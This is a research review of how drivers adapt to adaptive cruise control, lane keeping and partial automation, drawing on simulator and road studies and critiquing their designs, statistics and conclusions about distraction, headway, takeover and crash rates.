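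This reasoning holds only if drivers encounter the system's limits. Someone who believes that ACC brakes for stationary cars, and never comes up behind one, may believe it more firmly after a year of uneventful trips. Their misunderstanding would then persist or grow, just as adaptation does, so a study with repeated sessions has to expose drivers to those limits or test their understanding separately.

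Drivers also get used to the simulator and bored with the route, so the study needs a control group that makes the same number of drives without the system. Switching the system off at the end provides another test of adaptation, because drivers then control the car without its help.

| What happens over the sessions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mistakes become rarer after drivers meet the system's limits | Incomplete understanding |
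| Driving with the system becomes riskier while the control group stays the same | Behavioral adaptation |
| Both groups change by the same amount | Practice, boredom or fatigue |
| The groups still differ after the system is off | A carryover effect, or less practice at manual driving |

### Eight drives with a lane keeping system

In *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018), 48 people each made eight 20-minute drives on three days within a week. Miller randomly assigned 30 of them to use a lane keeping system and 18 to a control group that always drove manually. Miller and Boyle later published the driving and workload results as *Behavioral Adaptations to Lane Keeping Systems*.

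The participants drove a fixed-base simulator on a two-lane country road behind a car that averaged 50 mph (80 km/h). They were not allowed to overtake. The system steered the car along the center of the lane, so the drivers who used it did not have to steer, but they always controlled their own speed.

Everyone drove manually in drives 1, 2, 7 and 8, and the treated group had lane keeping in drives 3 to 6. In drives 2 to 7, a voice asked drivers to do touchscreen tasks, such as finding a song or dialing a number, at a comfortable pace. They completed about 26 tasks each in drive 2. The table gives estimates of the change from that level from Miller's statistical model.

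| Drive | Lane keeping for the treated group | Control group | Treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | On | +3.4 | +6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | On | +4.9 | +9.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | On | +5.9 | +10.8 | 4.9 |
| 6 | On | +6.4 | +12.3 | 5.9 |
| 7 | Off | +6.4 | +6.6 | 0.2 |

By drive 6, treated drivers were completing 12.3 more tasks than at baseline. But control drivers had gained 6.4 tasks from practice alone, so the system accounts for the remaining 5.9 (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 8.6). Without a control group, Miller would have overestimated the system's effect by a factor of about two.

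The effect also doubled between drives 3 and 6, although the system gave the same help each time. This increase is barely significant (p ≈ 0.04, calculated from the standard errors in the thesis), and it is what we would expect if drivers were adapting to the system.

Miller treats the number of tasks as a measure of drivers' willingness to take risks. However, each new task began automatically ten seconds after the last one ended, so drivers could not turn a task down and could only work faster or slower. A person who no longer has to steer can type faster without being more willing to take risks. The tasks therefore measured spare capacity at least as much as risk-taking, as did the assigned tasks in the Southampton experiments.

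### Giving up a safety margin

Spare capacity explains the results on time to collision (TTC) less convincingly. Lane keeping does not control speed, so a change in TTC comes from the driver, as did the higher speeds Melman and colleagues found with steering guidance. The table compares each group's TTC with its own level in drive 1, again calculated from Miller's model.

| Drive | Conditions | Control group | Treated group |
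|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tasks, everyone steering | +74% | +77% |
| 3 | Tasks, lane keeping for the treated group | +68% | +23% |
| 6 | Tasks, lane keeping for the treated group | +60% | +11% |
| 7 | Tasks, everyone steering | +54% | +1% |
| 8 | No tasks, everyone steering | −11% | −25% |

Both groups left a much larger margin when the tasks began in drive 2, presumably because they knew they would be looking away. The control drivers kept most of that margin as long as they had tasks to do. The treated drivers gave up most of theirs in the first drive with lane keeping, even though the system could not brake for them.

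They did not restore it in drive 7, when they again steered by hand and had the same tasks as before. For a woman aged 25 to 34 on a straight road, the model gives a typical TTC in drive 7 of 6.9 seconds for the control group and 3.9 seconds for the treated group.

This is the clearest sign of harmful adaptation in the experiment, but headway data would make it easier to interpret. Time to collision (TTC) depends on both the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Miller averaged TTC over stretches of road with a cutoff of 20 seconds, so treated drivers may have been following more closely, varying their speed more, or both.

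### Weaving and long glances after removal

In drive 7, the treated group's lane position variability (SDLP) was about 45 percent higher than expected from its first drive and the control group's changes (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 72 percent). The 45 percent comes from an estimated effect of 0.369 in Miller's analysis of SDLP on a logarithmic scale (e^0.369 = 1.45).

Drive 2 is a better baseline because it included the same tasks as drive 7. When the tasks began, the treated drivers' weaving had already risen by 0.124 more than the control group's on the same scale. Subtracting that gives e^(0.369 − 0.124) = 1.28, an increase of 28 percent relative to the control group. Treated drivers wove about 16 percent more in drive 7 than in drive 2, while control drivers wove about 9 percent less.

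The treated group's average SDLP rose from 43 to 52 cm. The simulated car had about 94 cm of room on each side. If its position followed a normal distribution around the lane center, part of the car would be outside the lane 3 percent of the time at an SDLP of 43 cm and 7 percent of the time at 52 cm. The real danger is harder to infer because many drivers cut the corner on an uphill bend with no oncoming traffic. Miller's suggestion that an extra 3 inches of variation over 1.5 minutes could become 5 feet over half an hour is mistaken, because standard deviation does not grow in proportion to driving time.

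Glances at the touchscreen changed as well. Miller compared them in drives 2 and 7, using 15 tasks from each drive.

| Glances at the touchscreen | Control, drive 2 | Control, drive 7 | Treated, drive 2 | Treated, drive 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 1.50 s | 1.50 s | 1.54 s | 1.90 s |
| Length that one glance in ten exceeds | 2.26 s | 2.20 s | 2.42 s | 3.01 s |
| Share longer than 2 seconds | 19% | 19% | 22% | 36% |

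Both groups spent less total time looking at the screen per task in drive 7 because they had learned the tasks, but treated drivers now used fewer, longer glances. A car at 50 mph travels 67 m during a 3-second glance.

Long glances away from the road do little harm to steering when the car steers itself, so the treated drivers may have picked up the habit in drives 3 to 6 and kept it after the system was removed. The habit could also explain some of the weaving, since drivers who look away for longer correct the steering less often.

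Drive 8 had no touchscreen tasks, yet the treated group's SDLP was still 20 percent above the predicted level (p = 0.043). That would suggest a loss of steering skill or attention beyond the long glances. But Miller's model treats the three road types in each drive as separate observations. If a driver's weaving rose or fell on all three together, the true uncertainty is larger, and correcting for this would probably raise the p value above 0.05.

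### Carryover or missing practice?

Drivers also pressed a button whenever a small motor on their neck vibrated, and slower responses indicated a higher workload. Miller reports that the treated group's workload was higher after the system was removed than before they used it. However, the estimates show that treated drivers responded 78 milliseconds faster in drive 7, after removal, than in drive 2, before they used the system. Control drivers improved more, by 125 milliseconds. The summary of *Behavioral Adaptations to Lane Keeping Systems* makes the safer claim that workload rose compared with when the system was on. Treated drivers responded about 55 milliseconds more slowly in drive 7 than in drive 6.

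Treated drivers may have improved less simply because they had less practice doing the tasks while steering. By the start of drive 7, they had done so in only one drive, compared with five for control drivers. Miller accepts that drivers may still have been learning to divide their time among the tasks.

Lack of practice does not fully explain the results. It should have left treated drivers about where they were in drive 2, but they wove more and took longer glances. A second control group could help to separate the effect of lack of practice from that of the lane keeping system. Its members would drive manually throughout and do the touchscreen tasks only in drives 2 and 7, so they would have as little practice as the treated group at doing the tasks while driving manually. If they also wove more in drive 7 than in drive 2, the lane keeping system would not be the cause.

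The experiment may underestimate carryover in everyday driving. Miller told drivers just before each drive whether the system would be on, which gave them a chance to prepare. A person who borrows a car without lane keeping, or whose system switches off where lane markings are worn, may not get that reminder.

### Did trust make the difference?

At the end of each day, treated drivers answered eight questions about their trust in the system, each from 1 to 10. Miller used a statistical method to sort the drivers into three groups, putting those with similar answers together.

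| Trust group | Drivers | Typical trust score, day 1 to day 3 | Mean glance, drive 2 to drive 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 1.28 to 1.63 s |
| Middle | 11 | 6.8 to 8.3 | 1.51 to 2.03 s |
| High | 13 | 8.8 to 9.0 | 1.67 to 1.89 s |

The results give little support to the claim in Miller's abstract that drivers with higher trust had the largest declines in performance. The increase in weaving did not differ significantly between the three trust groups (p = 0.75). Glances lengthened least in the high-trust group, by 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds in the low-trust group and 0.52 seconds in the middle group.

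The largest change was in the group whose trust grew the most. Drivers may adapt as they come to trust a system, which would leave those who trust it from the beginning with less room to change. The groups were small, so this explanation is only a hypothesis worth testing.

Trust in the system may also reflect how boldly someone already drove. The high-trust group took longer glances even in drive 2, when treated drivers had practiced with lane keeping for only a few minutes. None of the six low-trust drivers had received a moving violation in the previous five years, compared with 13 of the other 24. Giving two groups different descriptions of the same system, as suggested earlier, would show whether trust itself causes longer glances.

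### A more favorable result over four sessions

The Federal Highway Administration study also had 48 participants and reached a more optimistic conclusion. It used a moving-base simulator and assigned 12 drivers each to manual driving, lane keeping, cooperative ACC or both systems. Cooperative ACC lets cars exchange data so they can follow each other closely, and here it kept a headway of 0.5 seconds. Each driver drove an 18.5-mile (30 km) loop four times over about two weeks.

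Drivers in all four groups looked through the windshield about equally often in the first session. In the third and fourth sessions, both groups with ACC looked ahead significantly more than the manual group, which spent more time looking inside the car. The researchers suggest that drivers came to rely on ACC to hold their speed and checked the speedometer less, which would be a useful behavioral adaptation.

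Another possible reason is the very short headway. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a 0.5-second gap is only 9 m, which would give most people a reason to watch the car in front. The drivers also had nothing else to do, whereas Miller's drivers had a touchscreen task for most of the journey. He and colleagues similarly found, as described earlier, that automation freed attention for the road only when drivers had no secondary task.

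The statistics for change over time are less reliable than the comparisons between groups. The test of whether the groups changed differently across sessions gave a chi-squared value of 26,763. A value that large from 48 drivers suggests that the analysis treated every eye-tracker reading as independent, even though each driver contributed thousands of them.

### Why the emergency results are inconclusive

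Each driver faced two emergencies, a deer running across the road and a barrel rolling off a truck, one in session 1 and the other in session 4, the last. Crashes with the assistance systems should have increased if adaptation had made drivers less ready for emergencies, or decreased if drivers had merely misunderstood the systems at first.

| Drivers who crashed, out of 12 | Session 1 | Session 4 |
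|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Lane keeping | 9 (75%) | 11 (92%) |
| Cooperative ACC | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Both systems | 12 (100%) | 8 (67%) |

None of the changes was significant. The researchers conclude that repeated use did not impair emergency responses, at least over four sessions, but concede that they cannot use the results to distinguish adaptation from incomplete understanding.

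The test had little chance of detecting harm. Crash rates ran from 67 to 100 percent, so the emergencies were too hard for most people with or without assistance. Everyone in the group with both systems crashed in session 1, so its crash rate could not rise. The number of drivers was also small. The ACC and manual groups had the same crash rate in session 4, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −35 to +35 percentage points.

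Collision speed, which the researchers used to measure severity, fell only slightly, from an average of 39.2 mph in session 1 to 38.9 mph in session 4. They describe the decrease as marginally significant, but a crash that is 0.3 mph slower is hardly any safer for the driver. The speed limit was 40 mph, so both averages suggest that drivers had barely slowed down before they hit something.

The second emergency was also less of a surprise, which may be why manual drivers crashed less often in session 4. That could have hidden a decline caused by the systems. The shock in session 1 may also have prevented adaptation. Ratings of the systems stayed neutral throughout, whereas trust rose in Miller's experiment, where nothing went wrong.

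The least reassuring results came from drivers with lane keeping alone. They were less likely than the other groups to brake in the emergencies (p = 0.03), and they were the only group to crash more often in session 4. The researchers have no explanation. The difference in braking appeared across both sessions, so it does not seem to have developed with use. Drivers who did not brake may have tried to steer around the obstacle instead.

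A better version of this test would use an easier emergency, in which perhaps half of manual drivers could avoid a crash. Each driver would face it only once, in either session 1 or session 4. The two groups would need about 58 drivers each to detect an increase in the crash rate from 50 to 75 percent with 80 percent power.

The federal results are compatible with Miller's. The federal researchers never removed the systems, so they could not observe a carryover effect. Their lane keeping system also left the steering to the driver, vibrating the seat near the lane edge and correcting the car only when it crossed the line, whereas Miller's steered continuously. In Petermeijer's experiment, described earlier, drivers had trouble after strong continuous guidance shut down, but not after guidance that acted only near the lane edge.

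### Shorter headways after automated following

ACC and more advanced systems may also affect the gap people leave when they return to manual driving. Skottke and colleagues (2014) tested this in a simulator with an automated convoy, in which cars follow each other closely to save fuel and space. Nineteen people followed a car manually for 12 km, rode behind it for 33 km with speed and steering automated, and then drove another 12 km manually. During the automated stretch, the headway was 0.3 seconds, or about 8 m at 100 km/h.

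When the automation ended, the car ahead pulled away, so drivers had to choose a new gap themselves. Mean headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the automated stretch to 2.1 seconds after it, and the average minimum headway fell from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds. A few drivers followed at 0.5 seconds.

A control group of 22 people who drove manually for 60 km increased their headway over time, so the decrease in the automated group was not just an effect of spending a long time in the simulator. Lane position variability rose from 18 to 22 cm after automation, but it also rose in the control group, so fatigue or boredom is a likelier cause than a carryover effect from automation.

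The group comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers added the control group later and tested it at a different university, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups. The headway test also has 21 error degrees of freedom instead of the 39 expected with 41 people, and it is unclear whose data are missing.

Headway returned to its earlier level after about 10 km, or six minutes. Skottke and colleagues suggest that a 50 m gap may look longer after about 20 minutes at 8 m, or that drivers may have learned from the convoy that following closely does no harm. The quick recovery seems to fit a change in perception somewhat better, though a lesson from a short ride could also fade. Drivers may not have decided to accept more risk, since most people in the headway experiments described earlier felt little or no risk at 2 seconds or more.

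### Comparing two automated headways

If drivers copy the gap they have just experienced, a shorter automated headway should lead to a shorter manual one. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) compared automated headways of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds in the moving-base simulator at Leeds. The study analyzed 28 drivers, who alternated between about five minutes of automated driving and five minutes of manual driving on an urban road with a 40 mph limit. Each driver experienced both headways, and half had the shorter one first.

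Average headway in manual driving fell sharply, from 3.78 seconds before any automation to 2.7 seconds afterward. Some of the decrease could be due to growing familiarity with the simulator, because the baseline drive always came first and no group drove manually throughout. The baseline headway was long, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their distance because the simulator was new to them.

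Comparing the two settings avoids this problem. Drivers shortened their manual headway by 1.25 seconds after the 0.5-second setting and by 0.9 seconds after the 1.5-second setting. One can confidently attribute only the 0.35-second difference, about 6 m at 40 mph, to what the automation did.

Headway also fell further when a car was directly ahead at takeover (by 1.23 seconds) than when drivers had to catch up with a new one (0.92 seconds). With a car already ahead, drivers start at the gap the automation left, and some may keep part of it. The researchers tried to limit this effect by excluding the period before each driver settled into steady following.

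Half the drivers could watch the road during the automated stretches, and the others did a search task on a screen. Louw and colleagues expected the first group to adapt more because they could see the gap, but the two groups changed by about the same amount. Brief glances may be enough to get used to a gap, or drivers may have noticed the gap just after the request to take over.

Drivers judged their own behavior poorly. Most said that the 0.5-second gap was unsafe, yet they followed more closely after experiencing it. After the longer setting, the drivers who felt most strongly that automation had changed their driving tended to have changed in the opposite direction from the one they reported (correlation of −0.34). Asking drivers in a questionnaire whether a system has affected them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

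Both headway experiments used settings at or below the short end of what drivers normally choose, and neither shows what happens after ACC with a 2-second gap or how long the effect lasts in daily use. In the convoy experiment, the effect disappeared within minutes, but Miller's treated drivers averaged a smaller margin than the control group over a 20-minute drive. Dividing that drive into blocks would show whether the margin was recovering by the end.

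### From days to months

A week of laboratory driving is a short time in which to study adaptation. Miller cites research in which people took an average of 66 days to form a habit, while the treated drivers in the lane keeping experiment had the system for only about 80 minutes in the main drives. A study this short will miss adaptation that takes months, and a change that appears in the first hour may fade as the novelty wears off.

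Longer studies have produced mixed results. In *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, ten volunteers took part in a four-week trial on real highways. The researchers counted a driver as disengaged if both hands were off the wheel or the driver was using an electronic device. The odds of disengagement rose from the first two weeks to the last two, and rose more with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving. But the odds of handling a phone, and of taking both hands off the wheel, rose only in manual driving.

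These results are hard to reconcile unless the growth with ACC came from other devices, such as the car's own screen. With ten drivers, one or two people could also account for the growth. Reporting each driver's change would show whether they did.

Drivers' understanding of a system can improve over the same period, as it did in the month-long simulator study *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2020). A driver could therefore learn what a system cannot do while also developing a habit of looking away, and a single crash rate would not separate the two effects.

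AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) measures understanding separately. The researchers recruited people who had bought their first car with ACC in the previous six weeks. They tested how well these drivers understood a typical ACC system at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and after six months. Drivers also reported each week how far they had driven with ACC and whether it had done anything that confused them. After six months, they took part in a session at the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa.

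With records like these, an experimenter can check whether the drivers who respond badly in the simulator also misunderstand the system. If people who know its limits still look away for longer and respond late, better instruction is unlikely to help them. The weekly reports are also useful, because a driver who has used ACC for 5,000 km without meeting a stationary queue has had plenty of time to adapt to the system but no chance to learn what happens when it meets one. Adding a simulator session at the start would show how much each person's driving had changed, and adding a group of new owners whose cars lack ACC would show how much of that change came from the system.

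## Checking simulator results against real roads

A simulator has relative validity for an outcome if the effect has the same direction in the simulator as on the road, and absolute validity if the effect is also the same size. In the simulator experiment by Melman and colleagues, continuous steering guidance raised average speed by 7.6 km/h. If the same guidance raised speed by 3 km/h on a real road, the simulator would have relative but not absolute validity for speed. Relative validity is enough for deciding which of two designs encourages more speeding. Predicting crashes requires absolute validity, because the prediction depends on the size of the effect.

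### Direct comparisons of simulator and road

Mullen, Charlton and colleagues (2011) reviewed comparisons of simulator and road driving in *Simulator Validity* and concluded that simulator driving approximates road driving but does not exactly replicate it. For example, in *Driving Simulator Validation for Speed Research* (2002), Godley, Triggs and Fildes had 24 people drive a real car over rumble strips and 20 others do the same in a simulator. Both groups slowed for the strips in much the same way, but the group in the real car generally drove faster.

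Drivers' glances can match more closely between simulator and road. Wang, Mehler and colleagues (2010), in *The validity of driving simulation for assessing differences between in-vehicle informational interfaces*, asked drivers to enter addresses with a keypad, a touchscreen or a rotary knob. Measures of visual attention were very similar in both settings. The researchers told drivers when to enter an address, so they did not test whether drivers would be as likely to start the task on their own in the simulator as on the road.

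In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared takeovers by 26 people in a simulator with takeovers by 12 in a Tesla on a British motorway. Drivers generally took back control sooner on the road, though the times in the two settings were strongly correlated. None of these takeovers was urgent. The absolute validity of simulators is doubtful for braking force in emergencies, since far more drivers braked hard enough to trigger ABS in the Iowa simulator than on NHTSA's test track.

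### Do simulators exaggerate adaptation or understate it?

Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so people may take risks there that they would avoid in traffic. They may also leave ACC on as they approach a stopped car just to see whether it will brake. On the other hand, an hour-long session may be too short for people to become complacent, and they may drive more carefully than usual because they know a researcher is watching.

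The lack of danger in a simulator and the presence of a researcher affect people both with and without the system, so much of their influence may cancel out when the experimenter compares the two conditions. Curiosity about the system's limits and a lack of time to get used to it affect only drivers who have the system, so they can bias the comparison. Curiosity tends to exaggerate adaptation, which an experimenter can reduce by demonstrating the limits beforehand. Short exposure tends to hide adaptation, and adding sessions can reduce this problem.

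Some road evidence suggests that drivers are more careful at the start of a study. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed 30 commuters near Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks in cars with partial automation. The drivers texted very little in the first week and much more after that. Their smartphone use increased over the weeks whether or not automation was on. They may have stopped thinking about the cameras, or they may have been careful at first because the car was unfamiliar. Either way, a one-hour experiment would fall entirely within the careful period, so it might understate how much people text, though it could still accurately measure the difference that automation makes.

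### Speed and following distance

Road data do not support the large speed increase that Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found with ACC. In a field study by Malta and colleagues, ACC did not change mean speed (cited in Varotto, Mons and colleagues, 2022, *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*). This agrees with the average change of about zero across the nine early simulator experiments.

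In their own study, ten Dutch drivers used a BMW or a Tesla for a month without ACC or lane keeping, then for two months with both available. They drove an average of 12,442 km each. The researchers divided steady stretches of motorway driving into 10-second intervals and estimated the odds that a driver within the speed limit would be speeding in the next interval. With ACC on, those odds were 57 percent lower than in manual driving, after adjusting for current speed, acceleration and other factors.

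When drivers pressed the accelerator to override the ACC, however, the odds of speeding were about 13 times as high as in manual driving. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published estimates, runs from about 2 to 92, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, a study that counts only the time when ACC controls the speed will miss this speeding. The odds of speeding also rose with the time since the driver had switched ACC on.

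Drivers were less likely to move to within 1 second of the vehicle ahead when ACC was on. The odds fell by 93 percent in one brand of car and by 57 percent in the other, although the brands did not differ significantly in manual driving. The two systems' settings probably explain the difference, as Varotto and colleagues suggest. If so, much of this benefit is a direct effect of ACC.

Some simulator experiments and road data suggest opposite effects of ACC on headway. Drivers in Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis's simulator kept average headways of roughly 2.6 to 4.5 seconds without ACC, so a setting of 1.5 seconds brought them closer to the car ahead. On Dutch motorways, drivers were less than 1 second behind the vehicle ahead in a third of the intervals in which they were following one. The same setting would have increased their headways in those intervals. A simulator study with unrealistic manual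 headways can therefore get the direction of ACC's effect wrong. Before testing ACC, an experimenter should check that people's manual headways resemble those on the road being simulated.

In the Dutch study, the researchers also looked for changes in manual driving. After they accounted for whether the systems were on, neither speeding nor short headways differed significantly between the first month and the other two months. This is some evidence against a lasting carryover effect, but with only ten drivers, the study could have missed a modest one. It could also have missed a short-lived effect like the one in the automated convoy experiment, because the analysis included only steady stretches of driving.

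Pauwelussen and Feenstra, whose road study Varotto and colleagues summarize, did find a change right after drivers switched ACC off. The gap fell below 1 second in 32 percent of cases in the 10 seconds before the switch and in 65 percent in the 10 seconds after. But drivers often switch ACC off to do something it would prevent, such as closing up before overtaking, so the change may not be a carryover effect either.

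### Why the comparison condition matters

On real roads, the earlier warning against comparing periods with a system on and off applies to distraction as well as speed. Suppose half of a commute is easy and half is hard. With or without automation, a driver texts for 10 percent of the time on the easy half and 2 percent on the hard half. The driver has automation on for 80 percent of the easy half and 20 percent of the hard half. This driver will text for 8.4 percent of the time with automation on and 3.6 percent with it off, even though automation has no effect on texting.

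Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by having each driver go without automation on one randomly chosen day a week. They compared that day with another day that week with similar weather. People coding the videos first recorded the driver's behavior while tape covered the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on, so their expectations couldn't influence what they recorded.

| Behavior with automation | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with the day without automation |
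|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More (p = 0.016) | No significant difference (p = 0.35) |
| Texting | More (p = 0.029) | No significant difference (p = 0.49) |
| All secondary tasks | More (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.31) |
| Listening to the radio | More (p < 0.001) | More (p = 0.025) |

Automation appears to make drivers more tired and distracted in the usual comparison (middle column), but in the better one the only significant increase was in listening to the radio. Drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, conditions that probably also discouraged texting.

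The better comparison, between automated stretches and a day without automation, is still not quite fair. In the invented example, the driver would text for 6 percent of the time on a day without automation and 8.4 percent of the time with automation on. A fair comparison would use whole days, including the manual stretches of the day when automation was available. Texting would then take up 6 percent of the driving time on both days. Cooper and colleagues compared the automated stretches alone with the day without automation, which tends to make automation look worse than it is, so their null results are more reassuring.

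They do not rule out a moderate increase in distraction with automation, though. The study had 30 drivers and reported no confidence intervals, and secondary tasks were somewhat more common with automation even in the better comparison. Some drivers also forgot or misunderstood the rule. Of 317 videos from days meant to be without automation, 26 showed drivers using it, and the researchers excluded these.

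### Distraction in borrowed Volvos

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, reached a less reassuring conclusion. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a Volvo with ACC and a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for four weeks each. Ten people (group A) drove before a software update that made the automated steering available more continuously, ten (group B) drove after it, and nine (group C) drove after a second update with more insistent warnings to hold the wheel.

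The table gives the share of highway driving time people spent eating, grooming, handling a phone, using the car's controls for other things, or doing similar things with their hands and eyes.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

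*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), an IIHS news release about this study and another on Tesla drivers, states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of group C, but in groups A and B it is true only of the second half of the month. The whole-month averages, weighted by hours driven, were about 11 percent with Pilot Assist and 14 percent in manual driving for group A, and about 11 and 12 percent for group B.

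The increase over time in groups A and B is consistent with complacency taking weeks to develop, which a single simulator session would miss. But group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only about an hour in weeks 3 and 4, and group B for about 36 minutes, so a few trips could account for the increase. An earlier analysis of group A was also based on little use. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan said that drivers who had got used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the 2024 data, group A's drivers had both hands off for 6.2 percent of their Pilot Assist time in weeks 3 and 4, or roughly four minutes for the whole group.

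Group C provides the strongest evidence because its drivers used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. But they may have differed from the other drivers, since the researchers recruited them partly for their high highway mileage. Their training also emphasized the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard more about its limits. If the training explains the difference between the groups, that would support the idea that trust influences how closely people watch the road.

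All three groups also chose when to use Pilot Assist, and the study had no days without it. Part of group C's extra distraction may therefore come from using the system on easier stretches, as in Cooper's study. The analysis covered only limited-access highways at speeds above 25 mph (40 km/h), which reduces this problem but doesn't rule out differences in traffic. In the test-track study of ACC, the researchers decided when the system was on, and drivers were still slower to notice hazards.

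In the Leeds simulator, drivers had a DVD playing for about a third of the time with automation. On real roads, Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference in video watching between automated and manual driving. The simulator results may correctly predict that drivers will use the attention automation frees for other things, but not what those things will be.

In 2026, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers. Such interviews can reveal forms of adaptation that no experimenter thought to test, such as one driver's reliance on a parking alarm, but they cannot show how large a change is. The headway experiment at Leeds suggests that drivers may even be wrong about the direction of a change in their own driving.

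### When Super Cruise hands back control

Takeover experiments often put several urgent requests into an hour of driving. To see what drivers face on the road, researchers gave 14 people in the Boston area a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month each. This partial automation system allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. It disengaged itself 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles (33 km). The number per driver ranged from 0 to 52.

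Most of the 187 disengagements that the researchers analyzed happened in daylight and on dry roads. In 89 percent of them, the steering assistance ended but ACC stayed on. In the 10 seconds before a disengagement, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time. They took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering if both hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it.

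These times look similar to those in simulator studies, such as the 2.37 seconds that Radlmayr and colleagues found. But Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, so drivers had less reason to hurry. Their response times in these ordinary handovers do not show how quickly they could avoid a crash.

Simulator studies of conditional automation often measure how soon a distracted driver looks back at the road. In the Cadillacs, 80 percent of glances were already on the road before the disengagement. Afterward the share fell to 69 percent, while glances at the instrument display behind the wheel rose from 6 to 24 percent. Drivers began looking at the road more again after about 6 seconds. They were probably trying to find out what the system was doing, so a clearer display might shorten this distraction. A simulator study would miss this distraction if it stopped recording once the driver's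 eyes reached the road or a hand touched the wheel.

The study cannot validate experiments on silent failures or on takeover times in conditional automation, where drivers may be reading or watching a film when the request comes. Road tests of takeover times need to record what drivers were doing before each request and how much time they had.

### What driver monitoring changes

Many cars with partial automation check whether the driver is paying attention. The simplest method is a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel. Other cars use a camera to follow the driver's face or eyes. If the driver appears inattentive, the car issues a reminder, then usually a series of stronger warnings.

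A study of Tesla drivers that IIHS described in 2024 shows how people adapt to driver monitoring. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot system monitored drivers only through the steering sensor. In just over 12,000 miles of automated driving, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles (5 km). They usually responded within about 3 seconds, and only 72 warnings went beyond the first stage. Sixteen of these ended with the system locking the driver out, 12 of them involving the same driver.

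From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Video showed that drivers had become less attentive around the alerts, looking away more, doing more unrelated tasks and taking both hands off the wheel more often. They had learned to do what the sensor required before the warning escalated, and some then went straight back to what they had been doing.

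Warning counts are therefore a poor measure of attention. They can also make drivers look less attentive than they are, since drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the Tesla alerts. Cooper's study, in which warnings also became more frequent over the weeks, has the same problem. Of its 30 drivers, 29 had cars that checked for force on the steering wheel, so the increase could reflect a lighter grip as well as less attention.

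More insistent steering reminders did not clearly solve the problem in the Volvos either. Group C had the strongest warnings and was the most distracted, but the groups also differed in recruitment and training, so the effect of the warnings cannot be isolated.

Cameras measure attention more directly. The high share of glances at the road in the Super Cruise study is encouraging, but the study had no group without the camera, so it does not show that monitoring was the reason. A camera may also do little to correct people's beliefs about what the car can do. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53 percent of regular Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which required hands on the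 wheel. Different kinds of people buy these cars, so the survey cannot show whether hands-free driving caused the difference.

Another approach is to keep the driver involved in steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centering the car. After surveying 1,260 owners, IIHS suggested in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that the first design could help. The survey is a reason to run an experiment, for which a simulator is well suited. An experimenter could randomly assign drivers to a steering sensor, a camera or no monitoring, keep the automation otherwise the same, and have it fail without warning at the end. The result would then depend on how drivers handle a hazard, which is harder to fake than nudging the wheel.

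### Crash rates

Even a well-measured increase in distraction does not show whether a system raises the crash rate, because the system may also prevent crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with and without partial automation, using records from 17 American states. Many of the cars without partial automation had automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers the car back when it leaves its lane, so Cicchino could test whether partial automation added any safety benefit beyond those systems.

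A rate ratio below 1 in the table means fewer crashes with partial automation than with the relevant safety system alone. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting a car from behind | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
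| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

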